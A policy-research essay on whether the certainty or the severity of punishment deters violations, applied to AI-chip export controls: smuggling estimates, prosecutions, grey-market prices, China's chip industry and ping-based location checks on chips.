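A cleaner example comes from Queensland, Australia, which raised its speeding penalties on 1 July 2022. *Sanctions, Evasion, and Deterrence* (Gauriot and Wisniewska, 2026) compares drivers caught by speed cameras just before that date with those caught just after. Fines rose in every speed band, but penalty points rose only for driving 11 or 12 km/h over the limit, from one to three. Drivers who collect 12 points in three years can lose their licence. Among drivers caught by fixed cameras at 11 or 12 km/h over the limit, reoffending fell by 4.6 percentage points, or 13%. The bands where only the fine rose showed no comparable effect.

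The cameras were no more likely to catch anyone than before, so this was an effect of severity. The threat of losing a licence seems to have worked where higher fines did not. The comparison is imperfect because the same band also had the largest percentage rise in fines, from 183 to 431 Australian dollars.

The reform also increased evasion. Queensland sends the penalty to the car's registered owner, who can nominate someone else as the driver. Mobile cameras often photograph a car from behind, so the picture may not show who was driving. For mobile-camera offences in the 11–12 km/h band, more owners nominated another driver after the points went up. Gauriot and Wisniewska found no such increase with fixed cameras, which photograph the driver's face. Harsher penalties for chip smuggling could similarly give dealers more reason to put the company in someone else's name if investigators can't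 see who is behind a purchase.

### Does certainty work without severity?

Mendes and McDonald give the main dissent in *Putting Severity of Punishment Back in the Deterrence Package*. They argue that neither certainty nor severity can replace the other, and that many researchers missed the effect of severity because they used the wrong statistical model.

In deterrence theory, the expected punishment is the chance of being punished multiplied by the severity of the punishment. If the police arrest 40% of offenders, the courts convict half of those, and the average sentence is ten years, an offender can expect two years in prison. Adding five years to the sentence raises that by one year. But if only 1% of offenders end up in prison, the same five years add about 18 days. The effect of a longer sentence therefore depends on the chance of receiving it. Many studies instead used additive models,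 which estimate separate effects for arrests, convictions and sentence length, as if each worked alone.

Mendes and McDonald surveyed 39 analyses in 33 published studies. Analyses with additive models almost never found an effect of severity, but 15 of the 24 with multiplicative models did. An earlier study had applied an additive model to 1970 data on 31 or 32 American states and found that sentence length made no difference. Mendes and McDonald reanalysed the data using expected prison time per offence instead, and found less robbery, burglary and larceny in states where that time was longer. In another multiplicative model, which estimates a separate weight for each factor, severity mattered for robbery and burglary but not for larceny.

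The theoretical point is correct, but the evidence for it is weak. Expected punishment is calculated by dividing by the number of crimes, so a state with more crime automatically appears to punish less. Mendes and McDonald added a control for this and their result held. Nagin raises a bigger problem with the whole generation of studies that compared states in this way. Their data can't show whether punishment reduces crime or rising crime overwhelms the courts and shortens sentences. A multiplicative model doesn't solve that. *Certainty, Severity, and their Relative Deterrent Effects* argues that the greater weight on certainty could be a product of how researchers write their equations. That criticism applies to statistical comparisons of crime rates, and much less to experiments with police patrols.

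Nagin notes that a certain consequence deters only if people dislike it. One of the experiments in his review tested ways of getting people to pay overdue court fines, and the most effective was an imminent threat of jail, even for a short time. The experimenters called this "the miracle of the cells", and Nagin points out that they didn't call it the miracle of certainty.

Both sides expect no deterrence when either the penalty or the chance of getting caught is zero, however high the other is. They disagree about whether to increase a penalty that is already heavy, and on that question the better-designed studies support Nagin.

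### Swift and certain punishment

If certainty matters most, mild punishment should work as long as it always comes. Hawaii tested this on people on probation, most of them methamphetamine users. Under the ordinary system, they took a drug test about once a month, knew the date beforehand and often got away with failing, though a judge might eventually send them to prison for months or years. The HOPE programme, which began in 2004, replaced this with random tests about six times a month. Anyone who failed was arrested on the spot, usually had a hearing within 72 hours and typically spent a few days in jail.

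Bulman's *Hawaii HOPE* describes a one-year randomised trial in which 13% of drug tests in the HOPE group were positive, against 46% in the comparison group. The courts also sentenced HOPE participants to about half as many days behind bars, 138 against 267. Hawken and Kleiman (2009) reported in *Managing Drug Involved Probationers with Swift and Certain Sanctions* that judges who gave longer first sentences got no better results than those who gave shorter ones. They also warned that other places might not manage the close coordination between courts, police and probation officers that the programme needed.

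By 2015, 28 states had started similar programmes. A larger randomised trial, funded by the National Institute of Justice, began in 2012 and covered 1,504 people in Arkansas, Massachusetts, Oregon and Texas. The table shows its results, from the National Institute of Justice's *Rigorous Multi-Site Evaluation Finds HOPE Probation Model Offers No Advantage* (2018), beside those from Hawaii. The two trials defined some outcomes differently, so the useful comparison is between the groups within each trial.

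| Outcome | Hawaii: HOPE | Hawaii: ordinary probation | Four sites: HOPE | Four sites: ordinary probation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arrested again | 21% | 47% | 40% | 44% |
| Probation revoked | 7% | 15% | 25% | 22% |
| Missed appointments | 9% | 23% | 30% | 44% |

Poor implementation is probably not enough to explain the result. CrimeSolutions, the US Justice Department's register of programme evaluations, reports that the four sites followed the model with moderate to high fidelity, though not all of them held quick hearings or focused on higher-risk people. It also lists a 2020 article that disputes the description of the trial as a failed replication. Ordinary probation may have been better in these four places than in Hawaii, which would have left the programme less to improve. Independent reviewers at Straight Talk on Evidence found the new trial well conducted and thought the programme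 had spread too early.

The four-site programme did improve the behaviour that officers checked. Participants missed fewer appointments, were more likely to pay their fines and had fewer positive drug tests. But they were about as likely as non-participants to be arrested for a new crime. Frequent checks seem to improve the behaviour they measure, but not necessarily other behaviour. A company could pass every check on where its chips are and still break the rules on what it trains.

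The trial also weakens the case that swift punishment deters in its own right. Tyler (2025), summarising the literature, ranks the speed of punishment behind certainty and ahead of severity. Nagin is less sure, because few researchers have measured speed and the theory is ambiguous. Some people, for example, would rather get a jail term over with. For a dangerous training run, though, the main reason to act quickly is to stop the run, and that doesn't depend on how people respond to punishment.

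### Taxpayers and companies

AI companies have accountants and fixed addresses, so research on taxes and workplace rules may be a better guide than research on car thieves. In the most informative study, *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?* (2011), Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues selected a representative sample of more than 40,000 Danish taxpayers, and the tax authority thoroughly audited a random half of them.

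Evasion rates depended on who had reported the income. Taxpayers had evaded tax on only 0.3% of the income that third parties, such as employers and banks, reported directly to the tax authority. For income that taxpayers reported themselves, Kleven and colleagues put the evasion rate at 37%. The overall rate was low because third parties report 95% of all income in Denmark.

Evasion rates therefore differed more than a hundredfold within one country, under the same tax authority and penalties. The NBER's *Evidence from a Tax Audit Experiment in Denmark* attributes low evasion in rich countries mainly to third-party reporting, which makes cheating difficult, and much less to people's reluctance to cheat. The experiment randomised the audits but not the type of income, and people who want to cheat may choose work that lets them report their own earnings. Even so, such a large gap is hard to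 explain by self-selection alone.

Third-party reports work by making a particular lie almost certain to be caught. A worker who reports only half their salary contradicts a figure the tax office already has. The equivalent for compute would be a record from a cloud company, chip seller or electricity supplier to compare with the developer's own declaration. The record would need to come from a party with no interest in the lie, because an invoice from a shell company that the smuggler controls is another form of self-reporting.

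Inspections help as well. *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared businesses in dangerous industries that California's workplace safety agency had chosen at random for inspection with similar ones that could have been chosen but weren't. Injury rates fell by 9.4% at the inspected businesses, and the cost of injuries fell by 26%. The study found no harm to jobs or sales. But inspectors also give useful advice, such as pointing out a missing guard rail, and most employers don't want their workers hurt. Inspections would probably have less effect on a company that is deliberately hiding something.

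A small penalty can increase the behaviour it is meant to deter. *A Fine Is a Price* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2000) reports a 20-week study of ten day-care centres in Israel. After the first four weeks, six of the centres began to fine parents who collected their children more than ten minutes late. The fine was 10 shekels, then about $3. Late collections eventually rose to about twice the earlier number and stayed high after the centres dropped the fine.

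Late pickups were almost certain to be detected because a teacher had to wait with the child. Before the fine, parents may have felt guilty about being late or worried about what the centre would do. Afterwards, they knew the worst that could happen was a small fine. The study covered only ten day-care centres, and a vague threat doesn't always deter better than a clear one. But the study shows that a trivial penalty can deter less than no formal penalty, even when detection is almost certain. A rich AI company might similarly treat a modest fine for a late or incomplete report as a fee.

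### What violators believe

Someone deciding whether to cheat has to guess the probability of getting caught. In the surveys Nagin reviews, people who think punishment is more certain report less offending, or less intention to offend. The survey evidence on severity is harder to interpret. Paternoster and Iovanni describe a proposal that a severe penalty deters only when people think the chance of getting caught is high enough to make the threat credible.

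People's beliefs about punishment are often wrong. A year after Queensland's reform, a survey found that 66.7% of drivers couldn't identify the new lowest speeding bracket, even though the media had covered the new penalties since April 2022. The National Institute of Justice says harsher sentences do little to deter crime partly because criminals know little about the punishments for particular crimes. In a study that Nagin reviews, Hjalmarsson found that young American men raised their estimate of the chance of jail for car theft by only 5.2 percentage points when they became old enough to be tried in adult court.

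Governments can change beliefs directly. In the year after the Danish audits, the tax authority sent letters to randomly chosen taxpayers telling them that an audit was likely. According to the NBER summary, announcing a high probability of an audit produced substantial extra tax revenue. The government could also follow up on the letters, which named the people it would check.

A control can't deter violators who don't believe in it, however good it is. In the earlier example of a violator who keeps the gain, with G at 100, H at 10 and F at 200, a 50% chance of punishment makes the run a losing bet. But if the violator thinks the chance is 20%, the run seems worth 50, so the violator goes ahead. The control still catches half of such violators, and prevents half of the runs if it catches them in time, but it deters none of these violators.

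Overestimating the chance of being caught deters dealers for a while. If the real chance is 10% and dealers believe it is 50%, most will stay away, but the belief lasts only until someone tests it. If each deal is an independent gamble, a dealer would complete ten deals without being caught about 35% of the time at a 10% risk, but only 0.1% of the time at a 50% risk. A dealer who does so will lower their estimate, and probably tell others.

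Secrecy can help catch smugglers, but it weakens deterrence. A hidden tracker in a shipment of chips works best if smugglers don't know it exists, but it deters nobody until the first arrest becomes public. A publicly announced location check deters from the first day, but smugglers then know what they have to defeat. Secrecy may be worth more against a few very dangerous violators, while publicity is probably worth more against a large trade with many small dealers.

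### Chip dealers, AI companies and states

Officials can arrest dealers, just as they can arrest the offenders criminologists study. But Hawken and Kleiman explain the advantage of quick, certain punishment partly by the kind of people who commit crimes, many of them reckless and impulsive. Someone who spends months arranging shell companies and freight in three countries is neither, so dealers may respond more to long sentences than car thieves do. This is only a reasonable guess from the theory, because none of these studies includes people like these dealers. Deterring one dealer also does little if the price of smuggled chips rises and another dealer takes over the route.

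AI companies are more like the Danish taxpayers and the Californian employers, because they have staff, premises and a reason to stay on good terms with the authorities. Third-party records look like the most promising method to borrow from this research, at least for a developer that rents its machines. A developer that owns its data centres keeps most of its own records, though its chip supplier and electricity company still have some information. Queensland's results also suggest that the threat of losing access to chips would influence companies more than a larger fine, provided the government is willing to carry out the threat against a company it may regard as a national asset.

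All these studies measure average behaviour among many people. A 13% fall in repeat speeding or a 9.4% fall in injuries is a success for the agency responsible. But if controls cut the number of companies attempting a dangerous training run by 13%, one of the rest might still succeed, and the company least likely to be deterred is probably the one with the most to gain.

Very little of this evidence applies to a state. Governments don't face arrest, probation or an employer's disapproval, and they write the laws that their own laboratories follow. Records kept by foreign suppliers might still expose a false declaration, because a government can't easily rewrite them. The private firms that supply a state laboratory do have to worry about prison and lost business, so the findings on dealers may apply to them even when the final customer can't be punished.

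## How often are AI chip smugglers caught, and has that deterred them?

Nobody knows how often the authorities catch AI chip smugglers. The best available guess is that about a quarter of the chips smuggled to China are eventually discovered, usually after delivery. American prosecutors brought several of their biggest cases in 2026, too recently to show whether prosecution deters smugglers.

US export controls on AI chips are still the main real-world test of partial enforcement. Smugglers have evaded them on a large scale, and officials, reporters and researchers have documented part of the trade.

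### How many chips reach China

The most detailed estimate so far is *Diversion and resale*, published by the research organisation Epoch AI in April 2026. It puts the compute smuggled to China by the end of 2025 at a median of 660,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median is about a third of China's total compute and 3% of the world's, roughly what xAI had at the time. At the top of the interval, smuggled chips would make up more than half of China's compute. These figures cover only hardware that physically entered China, not chips that Chinese companies rented abroad, a practice US rules generally allowed at the time.

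Epoch AI estimated the number of chips smuggled into China from both ends of the trade. Its diversion method starts outside China, with a database of alleged cases from indictments and press investigations in 2024 and 2025. Those cases total almost 300,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI lowered that total because some allegations may be false and some chips may never have reached China, then raised it because investigators and reporters miss many cases. Its median estimate is about 530,000 H100-equivalents.

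The resale method starts inside China, where selling these chips is legal and dealers advertise. Epoch AI multiplied the number of dealers (38 to 150 in 2024, and 20 to 200 in 2025) by the number of chips each might handle, from about 200 to 12,000 a year. It also allowed for bigger dealers in mid-2025 and for chips that buyers import without a dealer. The median is about 700,000, with a range from 230,000 to 2.3 million. The final estimate combines the resale and diversion methods, giving more weight to diversion.

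The combined estimate has a narrower range than either method alone, but this is less reassuring than it would be if the methods didn't share some of the same press reports and cases. Two cases, servers from the American manufacturer Supermicro and chips missing from the Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed, make up almost nine-tenths of the diversion total. In Epoch AI's model, the share of the missing Megaspeed chips that reached China could be anywhere from none to all.

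Two earlier estimates are somewhat lower. CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) gives a median of about 140,000 chips for 2024, with a range of 10,000 to several hundred thousand. Aqib Zakaria, an analyst at ChinaTalk, extended that work to 2025. The table shows Epoch AI's comparison of the medians. Medians of uncertain quantities don't add up exactly, so the last column differs slightly from the sum of the other two.

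| Median estimate | 2024 | 2025 | Both years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips, CNAS and ChinaTalk | 136,000 | 216,000 | 378,000 |
| Chips, Epoch AI | 169,000 | 280,000 | 466,000 |
| H100-equivalents, CNAS and ChinaTalk | 103,000 | 312,000 | 452,000 |
| H100-equivalents, Epoch AI | 159,000 | 480,000 | 663,000 |

The gap is wider in H100-equivalents because Epoch AI assumes that smugglers carried more of the newer, faster chips. The broad agreement is weaker support than it looks, because ChinaTalk's projection starts from the CNAS figure and Epoch AI's resale method uses CNAS's assumptions about dealers.

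Public records show that AI chips are smuggled but cover very little of the trade. C4ADS (2026), a Washington non-profit that investigates illicit networks, found 50 diverted shipments between 2023 and 2025, worth about $13.4 million in total. The Supermicro case alone involves $2.5 billion. CNAS found 132 listings for controlled chips on three Chinese online marketplaces. The advertised stock implied around 100,000 H100s, though CNAS calls these data patchy and probably unreliable.

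### Where the 25% detection rate comes from

Epoch AI assumes that about 25% of diverted compute has been discovered. Measuring the share would require knowing how much compute was smuggled in total. Epoch AI based this estimate on research into tax evasion and corporate fraud, for which it cites detection rates of 25% and 33%. It gives the 90% range for chips as 10–80% in the main text and 10–60% in a note, without explaining the difference.

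The diversion estimate depends heavily on this assumption. Judging from its median of 530,000 H100-equivalents, Epoch AI seems to count about 130,000 of those publicly reported as having reached China, which it then divides by 25%. A rate of 10% would give 1.3 million, 60% about 220,000, and 80% about 160,000.

The resale method doesn't use the assumed detection rate, so it provides a rough check on that rate. If its median of 700,000 smuggled chips is right, the 130,000 known chips are about 19% of the total, which is close to the assumed rate. But its range of 230,000 to 2.3 million is consistent with any detection rate from about 6% to 57%.

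Epoch AI expects a higher detection rate for chip smuggling than for some other illicit trades, because catching a repeat offender also uncovers the earlier deals. The Danish tax office caught nearly all false salary claims because employers had already reported the salaries, but no comparable outside record follows a chip after its first sale, which is a reason to expect a lower rate. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a Senate committee that leaks probably came from his "customer's customer's customer", as Oreskovic (2026) reported in *DOJ charges three tech executives in Nvidia chip smuggling scheme involving Megaspeed*.

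Even if the 25% figure were accurate, it would not be p, the chance of punishment in the deterrence formula. Epoch AI counts a case as detected if a newspaper describes it, whether or not anyone is punished. The 25% is also a share of chips, whereas a dealer cares about the risk of each deal. If every dealer made ten deals, and getting caught in one exposed all ten, a 2.8% risk per deal would expose about a quarter of the chips.

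### Charges, pleas and penalties

In a joint statement with the Commerce Department on 17 November, the Department of Justice (2026) wrote that prosecutors had charged 17 defendants in six investigations of semiconductor smuggling since the Trump administration took office. They charged at least one more on 8 December. The table's middle column gives what prosecutors, regulators or reporters say happened, and its last column gives what is settled.

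| Case | Conduct described | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Supermicro | A co-founder and others diverted to China much of $2.5 billion in servers | The co-founder pleaded not guilty and awaits trial; prosecutors have not charged the company |
| Megaspeed | About 50,000 of the 136,000 Nvidia chips it imported are unaccounted for | Three people face charges over servers bought partly for Megaspeed; no verdict |
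| California company owner | He smuggled more than $300 million in servers to China | Arrest and indictment in October 2026 |
| Hao Global | It diverted 1,776 H100s | A plea deal supports the figure |
| Applied Materials | It illegally shipped $126 million in chipmaking equipment to China | Civil penalty of $252 million |
| Cadence | Staff transferred chip-design technology to a Chinese university | The company admitted it and agreed to pay $95 million |

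The large chip cases still rest on allegations. In the Supermicro case, according to Epoch AI, the indictment explicitly places only $510 million of the servers in China, during April and May 2025. Epoch AI interprets other passages to mean that at least half of the $2.5 billion of servers went there.

On 8 December, prosecutors added a Chinese businessman, Shuwei Shao, to the Supermicro case, alleging that he financed servers for Megaspeed and its customers, some with ties to the Chinese military (Department of Justice, *Three Defendants Charged In Superseding Indictment With Conspiring To Divert U.S. Technology*, 2026). Oreskovic notes that this seems to be the first time US law enforcement has officially linked Megaspeed to smuggling, and that the charges don't accuse Nvidia. Epoch AI had treated Megaspeed and the main buyer in that case as separate companies with different suppliers.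 If the new allegations are true, Epoch AI's two largest entries may partly overlap.

The October case is smaller, but the defendant allegedly sold the technology to the Chinese government itself, according to an FBI official quoted in the Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026).

### From first suspicion to action

Investigators took about two years to bring charges connected with Megaspeed. According to the joint statement, the Commerce Department opened an investigation in 2024 and asked Nvidia for sales records in May 2025. In June 2025 Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed, and American agents and Singaporean police inspected the company and interviewed its chief executive. The charges came in December 2026.

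Accounts conflict over why Commerce paused its Megaspeed inquiry. Stanciuc (2026), in *Commerce halted its Megaspeed probe after Nvidia's lawyer stepped in*, relayed a *New York Times* report that connected the pause to Nvidia's lawyer. EconoTimes' *U.S. Commerce Pauses Megaspeed Inquiry After Justice Department Request* (2026) attributes it to prosecutors, and the joint statement says that the Justice Department took the lead on the criminal side. Whichever account is right, the case shows why any estimate of p should include officials' willingness to act. Singapore's police found no offence but warned Megaspeed's chief executive and barred her from returning, according to The Straits Times' *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024* (2026), which adds that inquiries continue.

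The Supermicro case moved faster. Prosecutors say servers reached China in April and May 2025, and they announced the co-founder's arrest in March 2026, which left enough time for four consecutive ten-week training runs. In a third case, three people allegedly began working together in May 2023, and police arrested the first of them in March 2026. David Rybicki, a defence lawyer quoted in *Encrypted texts reveal how Nvidia chips and U.S. tech are being smuggled* (Gerut, 2026), says most such investigations take years.

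Some smuggling attempts fail before the chips are delivered. According to Gerut, prosecutors in Florida say one group got 400 A100s to China, while law enforcement disrupted two other attempts involving ten supercomputers with H100s and 50 separate H200s. The three people arrested in 2026 allegedly ordered 750 servers for $170 million, 600 of which contained controlled chips. One company's compliance checks stopped the order, and a second order for 500 servers also failed.

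These cases suggest that sellers' own checks can stop a large order before any chips move, which prosecutors rarely do. We can't calculate an interception rate from them, though, because Epoch AI's database leaves out attempts known to have failed, and many failed orders probably never become public.

### A small agency and larger fines

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which enforces export controls for the Commerce Department, had a budget of $191 million as of June 2025, according to CNAS. CNAS calculated that smugglers probably made about $140 million from three reported deals, compared with an annual enforcement budget of $55 million. *We're only seeing the tip of the chip-smuggling iceberg*, an opinion article in CyberScoop, puts federal spending on policing export controls at $122 million for 2025. The two enforcement figures evidently count different things, but both are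 small compared with a single $2.5 billion case.

That may change. Gerut reports that Congress has approved an extra $44 million and that the administration wants $450 million and 1,077 positions for fiscal 2027, which would double the number of people working on export controls.

Fines have already risen sharply. The joint statement claims an eighteen-fold increase in export penalties compared with the Biden administration. Gerut counts nearly $420 million in penalties and forfeitures over semiconductor technology for China in the 12 months to May 2026. Applied Materials and Cadence account for $347 million of that, and neither case involved AI chips. Both are established companies with assets the government can reach, so their penalties are weak evidence of the risk to a chip dealer working through a shell company.

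CSIS's *Trump Administration Ratchets Up Export Control Penalties* reports that government training and outreach for exporters slowed while fines rose. This shift is questionable, given the evidence that people respond more to the chance of getting caught than to the size of the penalty. Training matters because the companies whose compliance checks stop orders are the ones that understand the rules.

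### What smuggled chips cost

Grey-market prices are the most direct measure of what it costs to hide smuggling, since the buyer's premium has to cover all of the smuggler's expenses. Epoch AI's tables include three large H100 deals.

| Reported deal | Resale price | Resale price per chip | Manufacturer's price | Premium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 2,000 chips | $103 million | $51,500 | $50 million | 106% |
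| 2,400 chips | $120 million | $50,000 | Not given | Unknown |
| 4,800 chips | $230 million | $47,900 | $180 million | 28% |

The resale prices in the two deals are similar, at about $50,000 per H100. The premiums differ mainly because the manufacturer's price works out to $25,000 per chip in one deal and $37,500 in the other. One figure may cover only the chips, while the other includes the complete servers. At a resale price of $50,000, the premium is between 33% and 100% of the manufacturer's price. Epoch AI's rule of thumb is that smuggled chips sell for 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price.

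A Chinese lab buying 10,000 H100s would therefore pay $125 million to $250 million extra, which a large technology company could afford. CNAS also cites a *Financial Times* report from September 2024 that Nvidia's chips were cheaper to rent in China than in the United States. If that was typical, the premium was not keeping Chinese developers short of H100-class chips at the time.

Later prices are hard to compare with earlier ones. C4ADS found that Chinese universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted chips for $1.7 million between July 2025 and January 2026, or about $30,000 each. The records mix different purchases, and older or weaker chips would cost less.

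Hiding chips has drawbacks beyond the expense. Nvidia told Gerut that it gives no service or support to diverted systems and called diversion "a recipe for failure". Nvidia has an interest in saying so, and the hundreds of thousands of chips smuggled suggest that buyers manage without its support. But a large cluster without the manufacturer's help probably breaks down more often and takes longer to repair.

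### Does the deterrence formula stop a dealer?

The laboratory pays the premium to the dealer. Suppose a dealer sells 2,000 H100s for $100 million and spends $10 million on evading the controls. The chips cost the dealer either $50 million or $75 million, depending on which figure for the manufacturer's price is right. The dealer's gain before evasion costs, G, is then $50 million or $25 million.

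A dealer who gets paid before the authorities act keeps the gain, so deterrence requires p to be at least (G − H) / F. The fine in the Applied Materials case, exactly twice the value of the goods, is a benchmark for the penalty. The table also includes a dealer with only $50 million to lose, and one who faces no fine but loses the chips if officials seize them before the sale.

| Lowest chance that deters | Chips cost $25,000 each | Chips cost $37,500 each |
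|---|---|---|
| Fine of twice the goods' value | 40% | 10% |
| Dealer has only $50 million to lose | 80% | 30% |
| Seizure before the sale, no fine | 40% | 15% |

If a quarter of smuggled chips come to light and officials punish the dealer in half of those cases, the chance of punishment, p, is about 12%. That would deter only a dealer who has thin margins and could pay a $150 million fine. The chance per deal may be far below 12%, which would weaken deterrence further, given Stigler's point about small risks.

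Seizing the chips early deters about as well as the full fine, and it works even on a dealer with no other assets, because the dealer loses both the sale and the money already spent on the chips. If the customer pays in advance, however, the customer bears the loss and the dealer has less to fear.

The prospect of prison raises the penalty, F, for people within reach of American courts. At a 12% chance of punishment, the high-margin dealer would be deterred only if the whole penalty seemed as bad as losing more than $320 million. Ten years in prison might well be that bad for a Californian business owner. A dealer in Shenzhen who sells the same chips breaks no Chinese law and probably faces no such risk.

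Tighter enforcement also pushes some dealers out, and the resulting shortage raises the premium for those who remain. A dealer who sold 2,000 chips at $60,000 each instead of $50,000 would gain another $20 million. In the high-margin case, that would raise the chance of punishment needed to deter the dealer from 40% to 60%.

### Why smuggling rose in 2025

By Epoch AI's median estimates, smuggled compute tripled from 159,000 H100-equivalents in 2024 to 480,000 in 2025. The number of smuggled chips rose by only two-thirds. The rest of the increase came from more powerful chips, as Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips entered the trade and raised the average from about 0.9 to 1.7 H100-equivalents per chip.

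In April 2025 the United States also restricted the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed to comply with earlier rules. China had imported almost $18 billion worth of H20s, about 220,000 H100-equivalents, and the reward for smuggling jumped when that legal supply stopped. The *Financial Times* reported that more than $1 billion in AI chips reached China illegally between April and July. This does not prove that enforcement failed, because the incentive to smuggle had also grown.

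Smuggling can rise even as enforcement improves. If the ban doubled the number of chips that buyers wanted to smuggle, and enforcement stopped a quarter of them, smuggling would rise by 50% instead of doubling. Weaker enforcement and a smaller increase in demand could produce the same 50% rise.

A good series of grey-market prices would help to separate these explanations, because rising demand pushes up both prices and quantities, while easier smuggling pushes up quantities and lowers prices. The known prices come from a few large deals and a handful of university purchases, which isn't enough to show a trend. Epoch AI notes that grey-market buying seemed to ease when Washington lifted the H20 restriction in July 2025, which points towards demand. China then restricted H20 imports itself, and it is unclear whether smuggling picked up again.

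The estimate also ends in December 2025, before the Supermicro arrest, the Applied Materials penalty, the California arrest and the Megaspeed charges, which all came in 2026. A dealer deciding in mid-2025 could have known about some earlier cases, but not these. Epoch AI thinks the disruption of several large operations may have reduced smuggling since then, but checking this will require estimates for 2026.

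### What the controls achieved despite the leak

The controls still appear to have limited China's compute. If 660,000 H100-equivalents were 3% of the world's stock and a third of China's, China had about two million out of 22 million, or 9%, a small share for a country with several leading AI companies. China would have trailed the United States to some extent even without export controls, because American companies spend far more on data centres. No source separates the effect of the controls from the effect of spending.

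Smuggling supplied about half as much compute as China obtained from legal imports and its own factories. Much of the legal supply consisted of weaker chips. *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (Tang and Tran, 2026) cites an estimate that the H20 is six times less powerful than the H200, a more advanced version of the H100. The controls thus reduced the quality of the chips China could buy legally, and smuggled chips partly made up for this.

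Developers also got more out of the chips they could buy. Gupta, Walker and Reddie's *Whack-a-Chip* (2024) examined a large model from the Chinese company Tencent and concluded that the company could power it with H20s, which were legal at the time. The paper argues that such efficiency gains have eroded the advantage the controls gave the United States. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) also argues that hardware controls alone won't stop China from developing advanced AI.

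That is a high standard, and a control that falls short of it can still slow a rival down. Chinese developers' choices suggest that American chips remain worth a premium. CNAS had hardware data for 22 notable models developed entirely in China by 2025, and only two of them were trained on Chinese chips.

The controls also gave early warning about Megaspeed. Commerce officials suspected the company in 2024, and its supply from Nvidia ended in June 2025. Cutting off a supplier does not recover the chips it has already moved, but it can reduce the next year's supply. The cutoff may be the most useful result of enforcement so far, and it came 18 months before any charges over Megaspeed.

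### Do strict controls speed up China's chip industry?

Critics argue that keeping American chips out of China creates a market for Chinese ones. Tech Policy Press describes the Chinese manufacturer Huawei as the main beneficiary of the controls, because they protected it from foreign competition while Chinese demand grew. ITIF (2025), a Washington technology think tank, makes a similar case against the H20 ban, which cost Nvidia $5.5 billion, arguing that American chipmakers need sales abroad to pay for the next generation of products.

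Ansari cites a game-theoretic model by Yoon and colleagues that formalises this argument. In the model, very strict controls backfire and very loose ones let evasion continue, so the best level of strictness lies somewhere in between.

A made-up example shows how the backfire could work. Suppose a country smuggles in 200,000 chips a year at a premium of $20,000 each, or $4 billion a year, and could replace them by building factories for $30 billion. Over five years the premium comes to $20 billion, so the country keeps smuggling. If tougher enforcement doubles the premium and the country still wants as many chips, the five-year total rises to $40 billion and building the factories becomes cheaper. Once the factories are running, the controls no longer restrict that supply.

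The result depends on how long the controls have to work. Over three years, even the doubled premium costs only $24 billion, so the country wouldn't build. ICLE, a law and economics research centre, considers the timescale the crucial question. If AI systems that transform the economy arrive within two or three years, China may not have time to become self-sufficient. If they take a decade, China may catch up by then, in which case the controls would have hurt American companies and helped China catch up sooner.

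Recent progress in AI makes the shorter timeline more plausible than it was when the controls began. That strengthens the case for accepting some acceleration of Chinese chipmaking, though it doesn't settle the matter.

The example assumes that a government compares costs as a company would. Beijing also wants independence from American suppliers for its own sake, and its reaction to looser US rules shows how much it wants this. On 13 January 2026 the United States began reviewing licence applications for H200 sales to China case by case instead of presuming refusal. Sales to China may not exceed half of equivalent shipments to American users, and buyers must accept checks on who uses the chips. Tang and Tran cite an estimate that China could buy just under a million H200s under the policy, more than twice the number of comparable chips its own factories were likely to make that year.

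An H200 has more memory than an H100 but performs about as many operations a second, so the new licences could have supplied more compute than the 660,000 H100-equivalents that Epoch AI thinks smugglers delivered over two years. A modest improvement in catching smugglers matters less when a government can change the legal supply by that much.

According to Brookings' *Ball game's over* (June 2026), Chinese authorities had not let domestic AI companies buy the chips that American regulators had approved. Tang and Tran report that Beijing tied some approvals to purchases of Chinese chips. They conclude that the H200 policy has not changed China's push for its own technology, and that imports may be only a stopgap while domestic factories grow.

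Loosening the controls therefore doesn't seem to reverse China's push to replace American chips, which critics blame on the controls. The original restrictions may still have started that push or made it more urgent, and stricter ones might increase it again. But the critics' remedy, selling more American chips, has had a fair trial with the H20 and the H200, and Beijing limited purchases both times.

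How quickly China can replace American chips depends mainly on what its factories can make. In *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, Del Sozzo (2026) describes rapid growth in the computing and memory performance of Nvidia's chips, so the performance Chinese factories need to match keeps rising. Those factories need machines like those Applied Materials sells. Limits on chips encourage China to make its own, but strict limits on chipmaking equipment slow that effort, so evasion of the equipment controls could do more lasting damage than smuggling of finished chips.

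## How much would checking the location of chips add?

Location checks would give American officials an independent record of where chips are, which they usually lack after the first sale, and would probably produce many more leads for investigators. How much smuggling the checks would prevent depends on how many chips they cover and whether anyone follows up on the leads.

### How a ping locates a chip

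The best-developed method is ping-based location verification, which works in four steps:

1. A company or government runs trusted "landmark" servers at known places near the data centres that hold the chips.
2. A landmark server sends the chip a message containing a new random number and starts a clock.
3. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored inside it and sends back the result. The signature proves which chip answered, and the new number stops anyone from preparing the answer in advance.
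4. The server stops the clock and works out the greatest distance at which the chip could be.

Light travels about 300 km in a millisecond, and no signal is faster. A message has to reach the chip and come back, so the chip can be at most 150 km away for each millisecond of delay.

Suppose a chip should be in Singapore, next to a landmark server. Hainan, the nearest large part of China, is nearly 2,000 km away.

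| Reply time | Greatest possible distance | What the reply proves |
|---|---|---|
| 5 milliseconds | 750 km | The chip is not in China |
| 10 milliseconds | 1,500 km | The chip is not in China |
| 20 milliseconds | 3,000 km | Nothing certain; it could be in southern China |
| 60 milliseconds | 9,000 km | Nothing certain; it could be anywhere in China |

A slow reply doesn't prove the chip has moved, because network congestion also causes delays. But a smuggler can't speed up a reply, so a chip in Shenzhen can't pass for one in Singapore unless somebody extracts its key and puts the key on a machine near the landmark.

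The limits are loose in practice because signals in optical fibre travel at about two-thirds of the speed of light, cables rarely run straight, and the equipment at both ends takes time to respond. This looseness matters little for chips in Singapore. But Hanoi is less than 200 km from China, so a chip there would have to answer in about a millisecond to show it was not in China, and the landmark would need to be very close.

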